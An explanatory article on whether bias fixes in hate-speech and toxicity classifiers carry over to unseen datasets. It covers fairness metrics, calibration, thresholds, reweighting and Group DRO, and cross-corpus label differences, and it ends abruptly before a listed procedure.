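# Does bias mitigation in abusive-language classifiers hold on datasets unseen in training?

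## Abusive-language classifiers, their biases and what it means for a fix to hold

An abusive-language classifier is a computer model that labels a text as abusive or not abusive. Such classifiers include detectors of hate speech, toxicity and offensive language, which differ in what they count as abuse but work in much the same way. Social networks, news sites and forums use them because people post far more than moderators can read. These classifiers have a well-documented bias in that they flag harmless posts more often when the posts mention minority groups or use a minority dialect. Many methods reduce this bias on the dataset used to develop them. Separate tests are needed to show whether the reduction holds on posts from another platform, about other groups, in another language or under other labelling rules.

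### From labelled posts to a moderation decision

Building a classifier starts with a corpus, a collection of texts that people have labelled under one set of instructions. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*. The builder draws texts from a platform, often by searching for keywords. Annotators label each text according to an annotation scheme, the classes, definitions and instructions the builder gives them. Software turns the texts into numbers, and a model learns to predict the labels from those numbers. Builders use keyword searches to save money, because harmful posts make up no more than 3% of Twitter and a purely random sample would mean paying for many labels to find very little abuse.

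The finished model gives each new text a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Dixon, Li and colleagues built such a model at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, and described it in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, which is a false positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-abusive texts that a classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive texts that it misses.

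The error's effect on people depends on how a site uses the score. If the site deletes everything above the threshold, it becomes harder to discuss any subject where the word "gay" comes up naturally. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes comments in batches, the same bias may harm no author. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from unfairness, a property of its use.

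### How an identity term becomes evidence of abuse

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women". Jigsaw's corpus held 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments in the dataset that contain "gay" are toxic. The toxic share in Dixon and colleagues' general test set was 9.6%. A model that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would therefore be right about those comments more often than wrong. The model could in principle learn to use the surrounding words, but there are so few harmless examples that ignoring those words causes hardly any training errors.

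Such a link is a spurious association, meaning that it holds in one corpus but does not reflect what makes a text abusive. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give the example of toxicity classifiers predicting that "Some people are gay" is toxic and that "Some people are straight" is not, although the sentences differ by only one word. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) found that their classifier had also wrongly flagged a real tweet by a gay man who was delighted to see an openly queer actor in a leading film role.

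The words that mislead classifiers vary between platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, ranked the words most strongly tied to the hateful label on four platforms. On the white supremacist forum Stormfront, these words mainly concerned race, while on the social network Gab, religion was more prominent. Twitter's list included "rt", which marks a retweet and names no group. A fix based on a word list may therefore work on one corpus but miss the misleading words in another.

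### The first tests and the first remedies

An ordinary test set hides the problem because it is usually held back from the training corpus and has the same lopsided use of identity terms. Dixon and colleagues avoided this by writing sentence templates, half toxic and half harmless, and inserting identity terms into each. This produced 77,000 sentences, with every term appearing in the same contexts. Any difference in error rates between "gay" and "straight" must then come from the word itself.

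To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, choosing enough for each overrepresented term to bring its share of toxic examples down to the corpus average. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They measured bias by summing the absolute differences between each term's FPR and the overall FPR. This sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94. A model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead scored 77.72, so extra text alone did not help. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The experiment was careful for its date, but more than two thirds of the measured bias remained, and they did not test the model on a second corpus of real posts.

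Jigsaw later used the technique in Perspective, its public toxicity-scoring service. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Daniel Borkan and colleagues, compared the service's first model with a later one and found less bias around identity terms in the later model, though some remained.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, reported that a model trained on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. They generated 1,152 template sentences in pairs that differ only in the gender word. They then tried removing gender stereotypes from the word representations, swapping male and female words in the training set, and training first on a larger, less biased corpus. Combining the first two worked best. In one type of network, the gap in false negatives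 fell from 0.301 to 0.006 and the gap in false positives from 0.254 to 0.027.

Two other results in the same paper make these cuts less impressive. On the template sentences, the network's AUC (the chance that it scores a random abusive text above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing) rose only from 0.633 to 0.667, so its errors became equal for men and women but not much rarer. Park and colleagues also trained the same type of network on a different collection of tweets without any mitigation, meaning a change to data, training, prompt or threshold made to reduce bias against a group. Its false-positive gap was just 0.037, so the choice of corpus made almost as much difference to the gap as the best mitigation.

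### Three biases that need separate checks

Classifiers can also be biased against texts written in a dialect, even when those texts contain no identity term. African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, has its own grammar and spelling, and a model trained mostly on other English can mistake some of its everyday words for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites findings that classifiers label AAE tweets offensive up to twice as often as others. Adding harmless sentences about gay people to the training data has no obvious effect on this bias.

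The remaining bias is that a classifier may miss abuse against some groups more often than abuse against others. Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier was fairly good at catching anti-black racism and homophobia, which were common in the training tweets, but it misclassified a tweet demanding the deportation of Chinese people. Such errors are false negatives, so a test that counts only false positives will not detect them.

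Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and missed abuse have the same cause, which is that the systems respond to vocabulary and surface form instead of what a message does. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that both errors affect the same people. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in only one system was the most over-flagged language also the most under-protected. Even if they are wrong about the cause, they are right to warn that making a classifier less sensitive spares dialect speakers some false alarms but also removes some of their protection. FPR alone doesn't show this loss, because a model that flags nothing has a perfect FPR.

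### The datasets behind the tests

Researchers long tested classifiers in-corpus, on held-out text from the training corpus. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed studies that also tested out-of-corpus, on text from a different corpus. Performance often fell sharply, in several cases by about 30 points of macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a model finds each class without false alarms, averaged over the classes. Since the ability to recognise abuse often generalises poorly, nobody should assume that a bias fix generalises better. Checking this properly requires an unseen dataset, one with no text used to train, tune or select the model. Seven English-language corpora recur in this work, as training data in one study and as the unseen dataset in another.

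- Founta: Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, describe 80,000 tweets, mostly a random sample with some likely abuse mixed in, under the labels abusive, hateful, spam and normal; the copy behind *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of tests for hate-speech detectors, has 99,996.
- Davidson: 24,802 tweets, all containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon, which annotators sorted into hate speech, merely offensive language (about three quarters of the total) and neither.
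- Gab Hate Corpus: some 27,500 randomly sampled posts from Gab, a network that advertises free speech, with labels for assaults on human dignity, calls for violence and vulgar or offensive language.
- Stormfront: de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, present about 10,000 single sentences, of which 11% count as hate.
- Vidgen Reddit corpus: about 27,500 entries that its makers sampled by community, with separate labels for abuse of identities, of affiliations and of persons, and for harmless cases such as counter-speech.
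- Civil Comments: a large set of reader comments from news sites, for which Borkan and co-workers had crowd workers mark the identities that each comment mentions.
- HateXplain: Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, offer 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab with a label (hate, offensive or normal), the target group and the words that annotators gave as their reasons; *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) still uses it.

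A classifier can learn spurious associations specific to the corpus it is trained on. In HateXplain, 5,227 of the 5,935 hateful posts come from Gab, so a classifier could do rather well by learning to recognise how people write on Gab.

### Three meanings of "hold"

If a method has reduced bias on the Founta tweets, there are three ways to test whether the fix holds elsewhere. The first is direct transfer, where the trained model is run unchanged on an unseen dataset. This matches the situation of a forum that downloads a finished classifier. The second is carry-over, where the mitigated model is trained further on a new dataset without any mitigation, and the bias of the resulting model is measured. A company that adapts somebody else's model to its own posts is in this position. The third is refit, where the method is applied afresh while training on the other dataset. Refit reuses the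 method but not the trained model, so whoever uses it must be able to repeat the mitigation work.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A team trains a classifier on tweets and penalises it during training whenever it relies on the words "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish". The new dataset comes from a forum where users often attack the same three groups. The table gives the FPR on harmless posts that mention these groups.

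| Test | Trained on | Tested on | Without the method | With the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-corpus | tweets | tweets | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Direct transfer | tweets | forum | 26% | 13% | 13 points |
| Carry-over | tweets, then forum | forum | 22% | 21% | 1 point |
| Refit | forum | forum | 24% | 10% | 14 points |

The method passes on direct transfer because the model still gives the three words little weight when they appear in forum posts. It fails on carry-over because the second round of training has no penalty and plenty of abuse containing those words, so the model learns the association again. Refit works because it restores the penalty. If the forum's users attack Roma people instead, direct transfer may bring no benefit for posts about them, since "Roma" was never on the list, while refit with a longer list may work. Whether the fix generalises therefore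 depends on which test is used.

### Mitigation gain

The last column of the table is the mitigation gain, the fall in a bias measure from the unmitigated to the mitigated model when both face the same test set T:

gain(T) = bias(unmitigated model, T) − bias(mitigated model, T)

The unmitigated model is the same model trained on the same data without the mitigation. Evaluators have to score it on every test set, including new ones, to measure how much the mitigation helped. Suppose a mitigated classifier has an FPR of 12% on tweets and 4% on another forum. If the unmitigated classifier also has an FPR of 4% on that forum, the mitigation gained nothing there, even though the lower rate looks like an improvement. Perhaps harmless posts on the forum contain few misleading words, or perhaps the local slang is so unfamiliar that both models flag almost nothing, in which case the FNR will be very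 high. Conversely, a mitigated model with an FPR of 20% on a hard dataset has done well if the unmitigated model's FPR is 40%. Reports should include both rates, since a gain of 3 points removes most of a 4-point bias but only a small part of a 40-point one.

When testing whether mitigation carries over to a new dataset, it is less obvious which unmitigated model is the right comparison. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models on Stormfront and then on the Gab Hate Corpus, and measured the summed false positive rate (FPR) gap on template sentences. The gap was 20.01 for a model trained only on the Gab posts, 14.00 for one trained first on Stormfront without mitigation, and 12.23 for one trained first on Stormfront with mitigation. Roughly three quarters of the improvement from 20.01 to 12.23 therefore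 came from the additional training data. Mitigation accounts for the remaining 1.77, which is less than the spread of 3.3 that Jin and colleagues report for the mitigated model's result. Applying the mitigation directly on the Gab posts reduced the gap to 4.2.

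## Choosing a fairness measure and a decision threshold

The measured reduction in bias depends on the measure used, and a mitigation method can improve one measure while worsening another on the same comments. Some measures also change when a new dataset contains more abuse or a different sort of harmless post, even though the model would give any particular text the same score. A decision threshold that suits one dataset can flag far too much or too little in another.

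### Error rates at a given threshold

Let s be the score a classifier gives a text, t the threshold and g a group, here usually the texts that mention one identity. The classifier flags a text when s ≥ t. If P(A | B) stands for the share of B cases in which A is true, the group's error rates are

FPR(g) = P(s ≥ t | harmless, g)

FNR(g) = P(s < t | abusive, g)

These rates are easy to understand, which is a good reason to report them. But they describe the classifier at a single threshold, and they don't show whether the wrongly flagged posts score 0.51 or 0.99.

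As a formula, the summed gap that Dixon and colleagues used is

summed gap = Σ over g of |FPR − FPR(g)|

One fairness measure adds up the absolute differences between each group's false positive rate (FPR) and the overall FPR, which is calculated over all harmless texts in the test set. A matching measure uses false negative rates. The sum is zero when all groups have the same error rate, even a high one. It also grows with the number of identity terms, so sums over different word lists are not comparable. On real posts, the sum depends on how often each group comes up, because that determines the overall FPR. If three groups have FPRs of 30%, 10% and 10%, the sum is close to 40 percentage points when nearly all harmless posts concern the group at 30%, and close to 20 when hardly any do. Template sentences avoid this dependence on group frequency by using every term equally often.

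Equalised odds requires FPR(g) and FNR(g) to be the same for every group. A classifier that flags everything meets this requirement. One model in *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of models for hate-speech moderation, came close to flagging everything when it labelled almost every comment in one corpus as hate. Its macro-F1 was 0.220, against 0.431 for labelling every comment as harmless. Any gap in FPR between groups would have been tiny, since nearly every harmless comment was a false positive.

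Demographic parity requires equal flag rates, P(s ≥ t | g), across groups, regardless of what the texts contain. This fits abuse detection poorly. In Civil Comments, raters judged as toxic 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality but only 15% of those that mention men, so a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any subset after each identity group's texts are split into harmless and abusive. Accuracy is 1 − FPR(g) on a group's harmless texts and 1 − FNR(g) on its abusive texts, so the measure equals one minus the highest FPR or FNR of any group. It reveals a high error rate that a good average could hide. However, improvements for any other group don't change it, and when many noisy estimates are compared, the lowest often comes from a small group partly by chance.

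### Ranking and calibration

Many sites use scores to sort posts, or choose their own thresholds, so a measure that needs no threshold is attractive. Daniel Borkan and colleagues proposed three in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. All are AUCs, and they differ in which harmless and abusive texts they compare. The "background" is every text outside the group:

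Subgroup AUC = P(a harmless text in g scores below an abusive text in g)

BPSN AUC = P(a harmless text in g scores below an abusive background text)

BNSP AUC = P(a harmless background text scores below an abusive text in g)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". A low BPSN AUC means that harmless posts about the group often score higher than abusive posts that don't mention it, which produces false positives at many thresholds. A low BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") AUC indicates missed abuse in posts about the group. On template sentences with the word "gay", the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.57, hardly better than guessing, and the later version reached 0.84.

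AUC depends only on how scores are ranked. In one of Borkan's simulations, all scores for a group rose slightly and the BPSN AUC stayed at 0.99. If a site set its threshold using only background comments, some of the group's harmless comments could still score above it.

Calibration concerns whether a score means what it appears to mean. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are abusive. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), for which the evaluator sorts texts into bins by score:

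ECE(g) = Σ over bins b of [n(g,b) / n(g)] × |abusive share(g,b) − mean score(g,b)|

Here n(g) is the number of texts in the group and n(g,b) is the number of those in bin b. Low ECE does not make a model useful, because a model that gives every text the average rate of abuse as its score is well calibrated but can't separate abusive texts from the rest. The absolute value also hides whether the scores are too high or too low.

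The same absolute value also distorts comparisons between groups. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain that random errors above and below zero no longer cancel after the sign is removed. When the true error is zero, the measured error averages about 0.8 standard errors, so small groups, which have larger standard errors, look worse calibrated than large ones. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that apparent gaps between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients disappeared when the larger group was cut to the size of the smaller. The inflation matters less when the true error is large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports a mean ECE of 0.263 for samples of 50 texts and 0.240 for samples of 500. Comparing two models on the same group is therefore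 much safer than comparing two groups of different sizes.

### What happens when only the amount of abuse changes

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) examines what happens when a second platform has the same kinds of harmless and abusive posts about each group as the first, but in different proportions. The paper assumes that π(g), the share of texts about group g that are abusive, may change by a different amount for each group, while P(text | label, g) stays the same.

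FPR(g) counts only harmless texts in g. Their distribution has not changed, so neither has the distribution of their scores, and FPR(g) stays where it was at any fixed threshold. The same reasoning covers FNR(g), equalised odds and worst-group accuracy. It also covers the three AUCs, provided that the background keeps its own mix of groups. The flag rate behaves differently:

flag rate(g) = π(g) × [1 − FNR(g)] + [1 − π(g)] × FPR(g)

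With an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%, the classifier flags 17% of a group's posts when 10% of them are abusive and 38% when 40% are. If another group has the same error rates but stays at 10% abusive, the demographic parity gap between the two groups grows from 0 to 21 points, even though no text's score has changed. In the first group, the share of flagged posts that are abusive also rises from 47% to 84%.

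Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier with fixed thresholds can satisfy demographic parity at both the old and the new rates of abuse only if it is no better than guessing within each group, or if the changes in the groups' rates offset each other in one exact ratio. In their simulations, the parity gap grew from near zero to over 0.2, while the equalised-odds gap stayed around 0.03. Restoring parity with separate thresholds for each group raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. They built the simulated data on the assumption that platforms differ only in how much abuse they contain, so these results confirm the algebra but are not evidence that the assumption holds for real platforms.

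### Harmless posts come in several kinds

The assumption that error rates stay fixed is open to doubt for abusive language, for reasons raised in an earlier dispute about medical and industrial classifiers. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on fixed error rates when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary separately, or when the features cause the label. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that in many domains the label causes the features. An epidemic, for example, increases the number of patients but does not change the symptoms each one has.

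Abuse detection looks more like the cases that worried Webb and Ting, since annotators read the text before deciding on the label. Fawcett and Flach also concede the point about subclasses. Their example is telephone fraud, where the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If that mix changes, a fraud detector's FPR can change even when no type of customer behaves differently.

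Harmless posts about a minority are just as varied. They include plain mentions, news reports, quotations of abuse and slurs that members of the group have reclaimed for themselves. If w(k) is the share of kind k among a group's harmless posts, then

FPR(g) = Σ over k of w(k) × FPR(g,k)

In a hypothetical example, a mitigation method lowers the false positive rate on plain identity mentions from 20% to 10% but leaves it at 60% on reclaimed slurs. Two test sets contain these two kinds of text in different proportions.

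| Plain mentions / reclaimed slurs | FPR before the fix | FPR after the fix | Mitigation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 18 + 6 = 24% | 9 + 6 = 15% | 9 points |
| 40% / 60% | 8 + 36 = 44% | 4 + 36 = 40% | 4 points |

The model and the fix's effect on each kind of post are the same in both rows. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had lost more than half of the mitigation in transfer. The people whose posts are in the second row would still be right to complain, because the classifier flags 40% of their harmless posts.

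Perspective's developers aimed most of the harmless text they added at short comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* shows that the later version improved for most identities on real comments under 100 characters, but changed much less on comments of all lengths. The fix may not have extended to long comments, but the original model also had less bias there to remove. Either way, the measured gain depends on how many short comments the test set contains.

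One remedy is to choose the weights in advance instead of letting each corpus supply them. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, developed such a measure for a Google classifier whose FPR for one group of users was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. Human raters gave more of that group's harmless examples borderline ratings, which accounted for part of the gap. In the notation used here, their measure is

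conditional gap = Σ over k of p(k) × [FPR(g,k) − FPR(everyone else,k)]

The evaluator sets the weights p(k), for example to equal values. The same weighting also works for a single group's FPR. With equal weights for plain mentions and reclaimed slurs, the hypothetical fix lowers the FPR from 40% to 35% on both test sets, and the apparent loss in transfer disappears.

Weighting the FPR equally across types of text requires type labels and enough examples of each type, whereas the mix in identity-controlled test sentences is set when they are created. If a community mostly writes in the style that the classifier handles worst, equal weights also understate how often its members encounter false positives. The unweighted FPR should therefore appear next to the weighted one.

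### Reweighting and Group DRO on Civil Comments

A comparison of two widely used mitigations shows how far the measures can diverge on one test set. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 others. About 8% of the comments were toxic. Plain training minimises the average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) over all comments, and comments that mention no identity dominate that average.

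Reweighting gives each comment i the weight

w(i) = N / (G × n(i))

where N is the number of comments, G the number of groups and n(i) the size of the group to which comment i belongs. Groups here combine an identity with a label, such as "Muslim, harmless". With 160,000 comments in 20 groups, a comment from a group of 400 would count 20 times and one from a group of 100,000 only 0.08 times. Surana capped the weights at 50.

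Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In the version that Surana used, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each group a starting weight q(g), with all weights summing to 1.
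2. Take a batch of comments and compute each group's average loss L(g).
3. Multiply each q(g) by exp(η × L(g)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they again sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce Σ q(g) × L(g), then take the next batch.

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss until the model does better on them. Sagawa and colleagues found that this works only if something stops the model from fitting its training data perfectly, because a model with no training loss has no worst group to improve. On photographs of faces, Group DRO and plain training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. With a strong penalty on large model parameters, Group DRO reached 86.7% and plain training 37.8%. On a language task with early stopping, Group DRO scored 77.7%, plain training 66.4% and reweighting 64.8%.

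Surana's results for two of the eight identity groups are below. The calibration gap is the group's ECE minus the background's, and the error gap is the group's total error rate at a threshold of 0.5 minus the background's at the same threshold.

| Measure | Plain training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay/lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
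| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap, gay/lesbian | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Calibration gap, white | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments above 0.99, gay/lesbian | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Harmless comments above 0.99, white | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Error gap, gay/lesbian | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Error gap, white | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |

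Both mitigations improved BPSN AUC for all eight groups, and reweighting did best on seven. BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it, so the mitigations also increased the risk of missing abuse. Subgroup AUC hardly changed, which suggests that the models became no better at telling harmless from toxic comments about the same group.

For comments that mention white people, the error gap at a threshold of 0.5 even grew slightly under both methods. Surana does not split these errors into false positives and false negatives, so readers can't tell from the table how many harmless comments a site would wrongly remove.

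The extreme scores are more worrying. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless identity comments but raised a few almost to 1. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 after plain training, 0.99 after reweighting and 0.98 after Group DRO. A site that automatically deletes comments scoring above 0.9 would have kept this one after plain training but deleted it after either mitigation.

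Sending low-confidence predictions to human moderators doesn't catch such errors, because the model makes them with high confidence. Setting aside the 30% of comments with the least confident predictions cut the plain model's error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%, yet an error gap of 0.114 remained for comments about white people. Under Group DRO, setting comments aside raised the error rate on the rest.

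The calibration results are less reliable for groups with few comments. The plain model's largest gap, 0.134, comes from only 83 comments about Jewish people. Surana used 15 bins of equal width, a method that *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found strongly biased for small samples and well-calibrated models. If 83 scores from a perfectly calibrated model were spread evenly over 15 bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.13. Real scores cluster near zero, which lowers that figure, but noise could still account for much of the gap.

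The rise from 0.077 to 0.232 for comments about white people is more reliable, since both models scored the same 276 comments. Group DRO's gaps are tiny only because calibration on background comments worsened from 0.010 to 0.118, which left every group about equally badly calibrated.

The comparison may also be unfair to Group DRO. Surana reduced η from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilise training, and background comments ended up with 83% of the group weight, so training did not focus strongly on minority groups.

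### The transfer test left out the mitigated models

Surana also ran the plain classifier, without either mitigation, unchanged on 1,924 posts from HateXplain. AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, and the BPSN AUC values were close to 0.5. All the evidence on the two mitigations comes from the same corpus the models were trained on, so it is unknown whether the higher BPSN AUC from reweighting, the wider calibration gaps and the extreme scores would persist on another corpus.

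Surana considers fairness comparisons meaningless when a model performs at nearly chance level, which is reasonable. However, the labels may explain part of the collapse. Civil Comments counts rude and disrespectful comments as toxic, while the HateXplain test counted only posts labelled as hate speech, not those labelled offensive. High scores for offensive posts were therefore marked wrong, even though the classifier had been trained to give them. *To Jev or Not?* finds that current models have the most difficulty with this same distinction between offensive and hateful posts. A better test would run all three models on HateXplain twice, once with offensive posts counted as toxic and once with them excluded.

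### Why thresholds misfire, and when to retune them

Even a good ranking can come with a bad threshold. If only the amount of abuse changes, a fixed threshold keeps its FPR and FNR, but the scores no longer mean the same thing. Asiaee and Aryan give the correction for a calibrated score p:

new p = a × p / [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

where a is the new share of abusive texts divided by the old share, and b is the same ratio for harmless texts. Toxic texts make up 8% of Civil Comments and 30.9% of Surana's HateXplain test set. If nothing else differed, a score of 0.5 on Civil Comments would correspond to a probability of 0.84 on HateXplain. A site that wanted to flag everything more likely abusive than not would have to lower its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.16. Its FPR would then go up, although the model had become no worse.

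Other things usually differ too. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, point out that Perspective was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, while researchers apply it to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. On those platforms, a text that scores 0.8 does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being abusive, even if annotators would give each individual text the same label everywhere. For example, if insults and rap lyrics both tend to score 0.8, a smaller share of the texts at 0.8 will be abusive on a platform with more lyrics. The correction formula doesn't fix this. Wu and Resnick instead have people label a sample of comments from the new platform, then fit a new curve from scores to probabilities. They sample from across the score range because high scores are rare.

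Whether an evaluator should retune the threshold on the new corpus depends on who will use the classifier. Keeping the threshold from the original corpus shows how the model would perform on a forum that installs it with default settings, while retuning shows how it could perform if the forum first labelled some of its own posts. The evaluator should report both results whenever the overall flag rate or FNR differs noticeably between the corpora, or between the mitigated and unmitigated models.

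In an invented example, mitigation lowers a group's false positive rate (FPR) on a new forum from 20% to 12% at the old threshold, but raises its false negative rate (FNR) from 30% to 45%. Lowering the mitigated model's threshold until the FNR returns to 30% raises the FPR to 19%. So 7 of the 8 points gained came from making the classifier less sensitive, which the forum could have done by raising the original model's threshold. Retuning may also restore a gain that is missing at the old threshold, if the scores have shifted but still rank posts well.

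A fair comparison requires retuning both models' thresholds by the same rule. Dixon and colleagues, for instance, set each model's threshold where its overall FPR equals its overall FNR on ordinary comments. Separate thresholds for each identity are less promising. When Surana tuned them for the plain model within a single corpus, the error gap barely changed for comments about white people, from 0.199 to 0.197, and grew for comments about Muslims, from 0.093 to 0.112.

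The posts used to retune the threshold must stay out of the test set. Even then, the new dataset is no longer strictly unseen, so only the result at the fixed threshold measures direct transfer.

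## Choosing unseen datasets and reconciling their labels

An unseen dataset usually differs from the training corpus in several ways. Moving from tweets to forum posts, for example, changes the platform, the topics, perhaps the decade, and the instructions annotators followed. If a classifier's mitigation gain disappears on the new data, the evaluator can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible. It helps to decide in advance which difference matters for the intended use, then look for data in which the others change as little as possible.

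### Varying one difference at a time

A single corpus can sometimes supply both the training data and the unseen test data. HateXplain labels posts from Twitter and Gab under one annotation scheme, so an evaluator can train on the tweets and test on the Gab posts. The comparison is imperfect because most of the hateful posts come from Gab. To test for changes over time, an evaluator can train on a corpus's early comments and test on its late ones. The Wikipedia comments used by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, cover a long enough period for this, from 2004 to 2015.

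A single corpus can also be split by topic. *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023) did this with two Twitter corpora, Waseem and HatEval. Waseem's annotators labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither, while HatEval covers hate against women and immigrants.

Testing the effect of the sampling method requires a second corpus with a similar labeling scheme. *HateDay* (2024) is a representative sample of one day on Twitter, in which annotators labeled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, much as in Davidson and HateXplain. *HateDay* found that the usual academic test sets greatly overestimate how well classifiers detect hate in such a sample, partly because the classifiers mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones.

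The annotation scheme takes the most work to isolate, since someone has to label the same texts again under another definition. Comparisons that isolate one difference help find a cause, but a forum about to install a classifier will face all the differences together, so it should also test on the corpus that most resembles its own posts.

### One post, several labels

Annotation schemes define abuse differently. Hate speech attacks people as members of a group. Toxicity, in Jigsaw's sense, covers rude or disrespectful comments that may drive others out of a discussion, whoever they are aimed at. Offensiveness often includes any profanity, even when it targets nobody. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, showed that corpora also define supposedly the same category in different ways. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) adds that very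 few computer-science papers state their definition.

The labels below are for an invented tweet: "Came out as gay to my parents today. Fucking terrifying, but I did it." They are what each definition suggests, and real annotators might disagree. OLID is a corpus of 14,100 tweets labeled for offensiveness.

| Scheme | What counts | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| OLID | Profanity or a targeted insult | Offensive |
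| Founta, "abusive" class | Strongly rude or hurtful language, including shows of intense emotion | Possibly abusive |
| Wikipedia comments | Rudeness likely to make people leave | Probably not toxic |
| Davidson, "hate speech" class | Hatred or insults against a group | Not hate speech |
| Waseem | Racism or sexism | Neither |

If a classifier flags this tweet, the decision is correct under OLID's labels but a false positive under Davidson's hate label, even though the text, score and threshold are the same.

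The scheme can even change whether a mitigation appears to help or harm. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 posts that mention gay people. Of these, 100 are hateful, 200 swear without attacking anyone, and 700 do neither. Before mitigation, the classifier flags 80 of the hateful posts, 150 of the posts that only swear, and 40 of the rest. Afterwards, it flags 80, 100 and 35.

| What counts as abusive | FPR before | FPR after | FNR before | FNR after |
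|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate only | 190/900 = 21% | 135/900 = 15% | 20/100 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Hate or profanity | 40/700 = 6% | 35/700 = 5% | 70/300 = 23% | 120/300 = 40% |

Under the narrow definition, the mitigation stopped the classifier from flagging 55 harmless posts and caused it to miss no additional abusive ones. Under the broad definition, it prevented 5 false flags and caused the classifier to miss 50 more abusive posts.

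Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, measured how much classifiers' scores depend on the definition used for labelling. They had crowd workers relabel texts from existing corpora as toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful or any of these, then tested classifiers trained on the original labels. Relabelling changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.21. One classifier, trained to detect offensiveness on Davidson, scored 0.63 on Facebook comments with their original aggression labels, 0.83 with the toxicity labels and 0.56 with the offensiveness labels. These figures are rough because each definition had only 200 texts from four sources. Agreement between annotators was also low, so some of the change probably reflects disagreement between people rather than differences between definitions.

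### Mapping labels to a common definition

Anyone who tests across corpora needs a common definition, and the way to reach one should be explicit. A workable procedure is as follows.

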